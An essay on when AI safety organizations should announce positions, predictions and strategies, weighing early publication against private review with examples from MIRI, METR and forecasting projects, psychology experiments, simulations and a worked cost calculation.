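In December 2020 MIRI reported that one of its research programs had made too little progress and that its senior staff were looking for alternatives, but it had no new strategy to announce yet. From late 2021 it published long debates in which its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued with other AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, about how hard AI alignment was. This let critics challenge the pessimism behind MIRI's next strategy more than two years before MIRI announced it, and both sides'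 views were well known by the time it did.

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced a strategy that put policy first, communications second and research third. MIRI thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It had also seen the public and policymakers become much more willing to discuss the danger after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In May it said its goal was to persuade major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The team that worked on its older mathematical research left in June. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

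MIRI admitted that a program it had chosen and raised money for was not working, and it cut back, whereas the research on failing investments would lead one to fear that it would invest more. Announcing the failure three years before the new strategy may have helped, because staff could give up the old plan without first agreeing on a replacement.

But MIRI changed its strategy more than its beliefs. It already thought that advanced AI would probably be disastrous, and its failure to find a technical solution made it more pessimistic. Giving up on research fitted its leaders' beliefs much better than concluding that the danger was smaller would have. The change of chief executive and the sudden public interest in AI could also explain much of the timing.

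### Why early review is harder to see

Counting the changes that outsiders can see would be an unfair way to compare review before and after publication. When someone objects before publication, an organization can change the draft without outsiders learning what it would have said. Carlsmith thanked many people who had read the report before it was public, and any of them could have influenced the original 5% estimate. After publication, outsiders can compare the old text with the new, so they can see even a small correction to a survey result.

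The visible changes to Anthropic's reports and policy also suggest that later reviewers influence details more than conclusions. This may be because organizations defend their conclusions harder, or because the conclusions were sound. METR had not made the overall judgment of this risk itself and criticized Anthropic's argument for it, but agreed with that judgment in both of its reviews. This favors the second explanation, though METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to see the evidence.

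When the subject is changing quickly, a late review may be out of date by the time it appears. Sixteen weeks passed between July 15, the last day covered by the August report, and METR's review on November 5. If Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, they made as much progress in those weeks as they would previously have made in more than seven months. METR's review assessed whether the July models had crossed the threshold, and five days later Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met.

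## When to announce a position, a prediction or a strategy

An organization can usually publish a precise prediction early, as long as everyone expects it to change. It has more reason to hold back a position until people who might disagree have reviewed it. It has the most reason to hold back a strategy, because staff, funders and partners will start to rely on it. The evidence for this ordering is indirect, since most of it comes from experiments on individual students.

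### The case for waiting

Salamon and Rayhawk argued in *Cached Selves* (2009) that people infer their beliefs partly from what they remember saying. Somebody who makes agreeable remarks to win over a donor, or to keep colleagues working together, may end up believing them. This can happen without anyone questioning the remarks, so the worry applies even to organizations that never have to justify themselves.

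The essay relies on classic experiments, including one from 1959 in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell others that a boring experiment had been interesting. Those paid $20 still thought it was boring, but those paid $1 were more likely to say later that it had been interesting. Apparently $1 was too little to explain the lie, so they came to believe it. If organizations work the same way, a funder's hint may change what staff believe more than a demand would, because staff who give in to a demand know why they did.

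In another experiment, a volunteer asked homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their yards, and 19% agreed. Among homeowners who had accepted a three-inch sign two weeks earlier, 76% agreed. Even signing a petition to "keep America beautiful" raised the figure to nearly half.

According to a note added to the essay in 2021, most studies of priming, in which stray cues influence behavior, seem to have failed to replicate, and readers shouldn't adopt the essay's suggestions on the strength of the studies it cites. The payment and sign experiments tested commitment, not priming, so the note doesn't refute them, but it is a good reason not to trust their exact percentages. The pea experiment supports the same worry more directly, since its students used good information less well after writing down an estimate.

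Groups can also lose accuracy when their members announce preferences too soon. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, studied "hidden profiles", problems that a group can solve only by pooling what its members know. Suppose three colleagues are comparing two policies. All three know the same three advantages of policy B, and each also knows two advantages of policy A that the others don't. Each knows more advantages of B than of A, but together they know six advantages of A and only three of B.

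In three experiments, people who knew nothing about other group members' preferences were more likely to find the best option than people who were given made-up information about those preferences. Groups that began by sharing their real preferences also did worse because they paid less attention to the relevant information, according to the British Psychological Society's Research Digest. Mojzisch told the digest that 90% of group discussions start with members sharing their preferences. A director who opens a meeting by naming a favorite option may therefore lead the group to a worse decision before the organization publishes anything.

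### The case for speaking early

Publication reaches critics whom the authors would not have thought to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented a panel of experts who forecast AI progress. For one question, the experts estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a plain probability.

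The share of a panel that experts expect to choose a scenario is different from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but no expert would think that most of the panel might choose it. The institute corrected the wording after outside criticism, in which a pseudonymous reader called titotal apparently played an important part. The correction was easy to make because no plan or grant depended on the old sentence.

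*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) gives a more general argument for early discussion. It proposes that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their arguments. People are therefore good at finding flaws in other people's ideas but not in their own. An organization that thinks privately until it feels sure may mostly collect reasons for what it already believed.

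Their most striking evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, which show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but in one set of experiments 80% solved it in groups. Transcripts show that most participants changed their answers only after others had thoroughly convinced them, so they weren't just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest.

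This supports arguing early more than publishing early, since the groups talked privately and had nothing in print to defend. Mercier and Sperber also accept that people look harder for supporting reasons once they have stated an opinion, and that discussion among people who already agree strengthens their shared view.

The card puzzle also has an answer that anyone can check, unlike most questions about AI risk, where argument seems to achieve less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes an eight-week project in which neither side changed its views much. Matthews, a journalist who wrote about the project, concluded that a lack of exposure to other views could not explain the disagreement.

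Early announcement has other benefits that don't depend on psychology. A forecaster earns credit for a prediction only by publishing it before the event. Partners can't plan around a strategy they haven't heard of, and two organizations may hire people for the same job because neither knew of the other's plans. Some decisions also have deadlines. If a legislature votes on March 1, an analysis that arrives on March 15 can't inform the vote. Tetlock and Mellers likewise note that even accurate intelligence analysis may have little value if it arrives too late.

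### Stubborn advocates in a diverse field

Even if taking a public position makes each organization more stubborn, a field with committed advocates on several sides may still reach better conclusions. Mercier and Sperber see this as a division of labor in which each person looks for arguments on one side and the group then tests them. This works if the members disagree but all want the truth.

Gabriel and O'Connor's *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (2026) illustrates a related benefit with a computer simulation. The members of a simulated group choose between two arms of a slot machine, one paying out on 50% of pulls and the other on 49.9%. In each round, every member makes 1,000 pulls on whichever arm currently looks better and shares the results with everyone.

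Members with confirmation bias don't always use other members' results. They accept a result with probability

λ^t

where λ is how likely the result seemed to them beforehand and t is the strength of their bias. If λ is 0.1, an unbiased member (t = 0) always accepts the result. A member with t = 0.25 accepts it 56% of the time, and one with t = 0.75 about 18% of the time.

Groups with stronger biases settled on the better arm more often. An open-minded group can abandon the better arm after an unlucky run of pulls, and once everyone has stopped trying it, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Stubborn members keep trying it for longer. But biased groups also took longer to agree, and Gabriel and O'Connor note that a group that must act soon may want less stubbornness. In their earlier work, some groups split permanently into camps when members rejected unlikely results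 outright.

Peters, a philosopher of science, similarly argues that researchers who set out to confirm a conclusion can make a scientific community more reliable even when the habit harms their own thinking. Zollman, who used a comparable simulation, warns that small changes in such a community's social structure can take its performance from excellent to terrible.

The simulation only weakly supports letting any particular AI safety organization commit early. Its members shared all their results honestly and started with different preferences, whereas organizations that recruit from the same circles may all start on the same side. A wrong choice in the simulation also reduced payouts by only 0.1 percentage points. An organization that backs a harmful law could do much more damage before the rest of the field corrects it.

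### A calculation

Whether to wait depends largely on how much harder it becomes to correct an error after going public. Let *p* be the chance that a position is right and *q* the chance that a review exposes the error if it is wrong. Let *b* be the chance that the organization acts on that finding before going public, and *a* the chance that it does so afterwards. *L* is the loss from promoting an error, and *d* is the cost of delay if the position is right. Waiting pays when

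(1 − *p*) × *q* × (*b* − *a*) × *L* > *p* × *d*

The left side is the loss that the organization can expect to avoid by waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of delaying something true. Suppose *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.7, *b* is 0.9, *a* is 0.4 and *L* is 10. The left side is then

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.4

Dividing by 0.6 shows that waiting is better if *d* is below about 2.3, or 23% of the loss from promoting an error. If the organization corrects itself well in public, so that *a* is 0.8, waiting is better only if *d* is below about 0.5. If each month of delay adds 0.5 to *d*, a four-month review is worthwhile in the first case, but even a one-month review is slightly too long in the second.

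All these numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured *b* − *a* for organizations. If it were 26 points, the gap between uncommitted and committed students in the pea experiment, the limit would be about 1.2. But the gap may differ for organizations, because the students had no colleagues, funders or press office to consider.

Overconfidence leads organizations to publish too soon. If the staff think *p* is 0.9 when it is 0.6, they will calculate a limit of about 0.4 instead of 2.3. An organization can reduce this problem by asking someone outside the project to estimate *p*.

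Outside critics could find errors that private reviewers miss, but an organization that waits for private review still meets those critics when it publishes. Suppose private reviewers would find 70% of errors, and public critics would find the same ones and another 20%. The extra 20% come to light only after publication in either case, so the formula can leave them out of the comparison. Outside criticism is thus a strong reason to publish eventually, but a weaker reason to skip private review. It favors speed mainly when an error does harm every month that it goes unnoticed, or when organizations that postpone publication tend never to publish.

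Publicly reversing a position damages one's reputation, which is another reason to wait. If each reversal carries a penalty of 1, one limit rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 and the other from about 0.5 to 0.8.

### Predictions

People who announce a precise prediction can remain almost as willing to revise it as if they had kept it private. Tournament forecasters often revised their recorded probabilities, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates both earlier and later after wide publicity. Delaying publication of such a prediction therefore has little benefit, and publishing early starts a track record.

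The prediction has to be precise. Critics can dispute "There is a 30% chance that the US Congress will require outside audits of advanced AI models before 2029" now and score it later, but "Governments will soon take AI seriously" is too vague for either. Forecasters should also say when they will next revise their number. Nobody has tested whether announcing a revision date makes public forecasters revise better, but it should at least make a change look less like backing down.

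Even precise predictions can be hard to score. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a warning can prevent what it predicts, and cite the Y2K computer bug as a still-disputed example. If an AI safety group predicts a disaster, governments respond with new rules, and no disaster happens, that won't show that the group was wrong. A prediction that applies only if no new rules pass avoids this problem, but nobody can score it if rules do pass.

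Deadlines also make predictions hard to judge. Tetlock and Mellers describe an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years but not within five, and ask whether to call that expert wrong. The collapse came in 1991, so the expert was mistaken about the date but much closer than most others. Forecasters can deal with this by giving probabilities for several dates.

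A prediction becomes harder to revise when an organization also uses it for another purpose, such as fundraising. If the organization tells donors that AI will probably surpass human experts by 2029, moving the date to 2035 may upset those who gave because of the earlier date. Basing the appeal on a range of dates is safer, because the forecasters can then change their median without undermining the budget.

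### Positions and the known audience

An organization that publishes a position learns who agrees with it. If a think tank endorses a bill, the bill's sponsors will thank it and opponents will complain, and next time it will know what each side wants to hear. But staff often know most of this already. A group that has campaigned for regulation for years can predict most of the reactions before it publishes. Waiting to publish is most useful when the question is new to the organization and reviewers could still persuade it either way.

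Many organizations also know their most important audience in advance. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, writes that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Many of its grantees could not find another majority funder if it withdrew. Lewars reports sitting in strategy meetings where organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?"

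This is one person's account, and Lewars, who advises donors and manages a fund, admits to a conflict of interest. The question is also a sensible one for people whose salaries depend on the answer. But their situation resembles the one in which participants in Tetlock's experiments conformed, since the grantees are still undecided and think they can guess their audience's opinion. They could therefore conform even if the funder neither demands agreement nor wants it.

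*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes a similar problem with reviews of how people reach decisions. In most of the laboratory studies, participants did not know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they tried to reason in a way that anyone could accept. Employees usually know what their reviewers approve of and can satisfy them by following the accepted procedure, even if it is a bad one. The benefits found in the laboratory may therefore not carry over to an organization whose reviewers apply familiar standards.

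An organization that consults only its funders and allies before deciding therefore invites conformity, and also learns little from their approval. Suppose it gives its position a 60% chance of being right, which is odds of 3 to 2. An ally would approve 95% of right positions and 85% of wrong ones. If the ally approves, the odds become

3/2 × 95/85 ≈ 1.68

which raises the chance only to about 63%. A more demanding reviewer would approve 80% of right positions and 30% of wrong ones. That reviewer's approval would raise the odds to

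3/2 × 80/30 = 4

or 80%, and an objection would lower the chance to 30%. An objection from the ally would be nearly as informative, lowering it to 33%, but the ally objects only 9% of the time.

Organizations therefore need some reviewers whose verdict they cannot predict. The verdict must also depend on the quality of the argument, since a random verdict would be unpredictable too. Staff can test for predictability by writing down, before they send out a draft, how likely each reviewer is to object. If every estimate is below 10%, they should look for other reviewers.

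It also helps to hide what the organization wants. Reviewers can compare two options without knowing which staff prefer, and staff can write the draft without knowing who will review it. The funder can still comment, preferably after the independent reviewers have finished, so that a grant officer's first reaction doesn't set the direction.

Reviewers from the other side are useful if both sides can agree on what would settle the matter. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a method in which opposing scientists design decisive tests together. An organization and a critic could similarly agree, before the analysis starts, on which result would count against the organization's position. Without such an agreement, staff can predict a known opponent's views as easily as a known ally's, and may simply prepare replies.

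The wording of the request may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify/defend your views" with asking them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They suspect people respond better to a request that sounds curious and respectful, but researchers have not yet fully studied these differences in wording.

Two or three reviewers who disagree with one another may be enough for a short position paper. Tetlock warned Beck that answering to many different audiences at once can lead to "analysis paralysis".

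### Strategies

A strategy is harder to reverse because other people make plans around it. Suppose an organization announces a three-year program on AI audits, hires six people, and persuades a partner to close its own program. If the new program turns out after a year to be a bad idea, the director may be willing to admit it, but six jobs and a partnership still depend on the program. Experiments on failing investments give only mixed evidence that people put more money into their own mistakes, so the case for reviewing a strategy early rests mainly on other people's dependence on it.

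Keeping a plan secret for a long time is also harmful, because staff can't test it, and many of the best objections will come from the people who would have to carry it out. An organization can avoid this by announcing a strategy in stages. It might first publish the question and the options, then commit to a six-month trial and say in advance what result would end it. MIRI did something similar when it announced that a research program had failed and then announced a new strategy three years later.

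Sometimes an organization wants its strategy to be hard to reverse. If an AI company promises to stop training a model under certain conditions, competitors and governments will rely on the promise only if breaking it would hurt the company. In the calculation above, the company deliberately lowers *a* by making such a promise. The promise therefore needs an especially careful review beforehand, including of whether the company would keep it when a competitor pulls ahead.

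Announcements that commit a whole field raise a further problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can act alone, the most optimistic of them will act, even if the others think it unwise. Suppose five organizations each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that a risky announcement is safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

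Lewars discusses this as an objection to having more large funders, and replies that a few funders who compare notes can mostly avoid it. Organizations considering a risky announcement can compare notes too, ideally after writing down their separate judgments, because otherwise they may agree without much thought.

### Private review, drafts, probabilities and dates

Organizations can combine several ways of announcing a view that make it easier to correct.

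| Form | Main advantage | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private review | Can find errors before anyone relies on the claim | The organization can choose friendly reviewers | Positions and strategies |
| Published draft | Reaches unknown critics | Readers may treat it as final | Long reports with claims that outsiders can check |
| Stated probability | Allows small revisions | Can make ignorance look like knowledge | Predictions |
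| Dated review | Makes reconsideration routine | Can become a formality | Strategies and lasting positions |

Private review is the only one of these that comes before any public commitment, but outsiders can't tell whether it was serious. Tetlock and Mellers note that colleagues may miss errors in a draft because they think too much alike or because dogmatic superiors have intimidated them. Publishing the reviews and replies with the final text gives outsiders some way to check. Reviewers who know their reviews will be published may be more careful, but they may also hold back criticism that would embarrass a friend.

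Publishing a draft brings in more people and signals that the authors expect changes. It is unknown whether the word "draft" makes authors more willing to revise. The label probably works better for a forty-page report than for a headline recommendation, which journalists and opponents will quote even if the cover says "draft". An organization can publish its evidence and reasoning as a draft and leave the recommendation blank until the comments are in. This gives critics less to criticize, but it also leaves the authors with no public conclusion to defend.

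A stated probability lets an author move from 70% to 54% without saying "I was wrong". Salamon and Rayhawk similarly suggest avoiding claims that would be embarrassing to retract, and telling people in advance that one often changes one's mind. Taken too far, this advice produces claims so vague that nobody can show them to be wrong, a problem that a stated probability avoids because readers can score it.

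*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can mislead when people know little. Its example is a die on which one side certainly has a star and three other sides might. A gambler could defend putting the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, by counting only the known star, or at 4/6, by counting every side that might have one. Reporting both numbers shows how much is unknown.

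This is a reasonable objection to saying "5%" about a catastrophe that nobody understands well. A range can also be updated with evidence. If the gambler learns that one of the three uncertain sides is blank, the upper bound falls to 3/6. But a wide range is harder to score, and an author who says "between 1% and 90%" takes almost no risk of being wrong. A single number is usually more useful for events that will be settled within a few years. For longer-term questions, an author can give a range and explain what would narrow it.

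Setting a review date commits an organization to reconsidering its view even if no one has complained. The organization should state in advance what evidence would matter, and it should give reasons for its conclusion even if the view stays the same. Someone who did not write the original position should lead the review. Tetlock and Mellers warn that procedures of this kind can become bureaucratic rituals. A review that has confirmed the strategy five years in a row may have become one, though the strategy may also be good.

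Organizations could use these reviews to estimate their own *a* and *b*. For each serious error that reviewers found, the organization would record whether they found it before or after publication and what it did about the error. If it corrected 18 of 20 errors found before publication and 8 of 20 found afterwards, the estimates would be 0.9 and 0.4. The comparison would be rough, since errors that survive until publication may be harder to fix or easier to dispute. To make it fairer, someone outside the organization could rate how serious and clear each error was without knowing when it was found.
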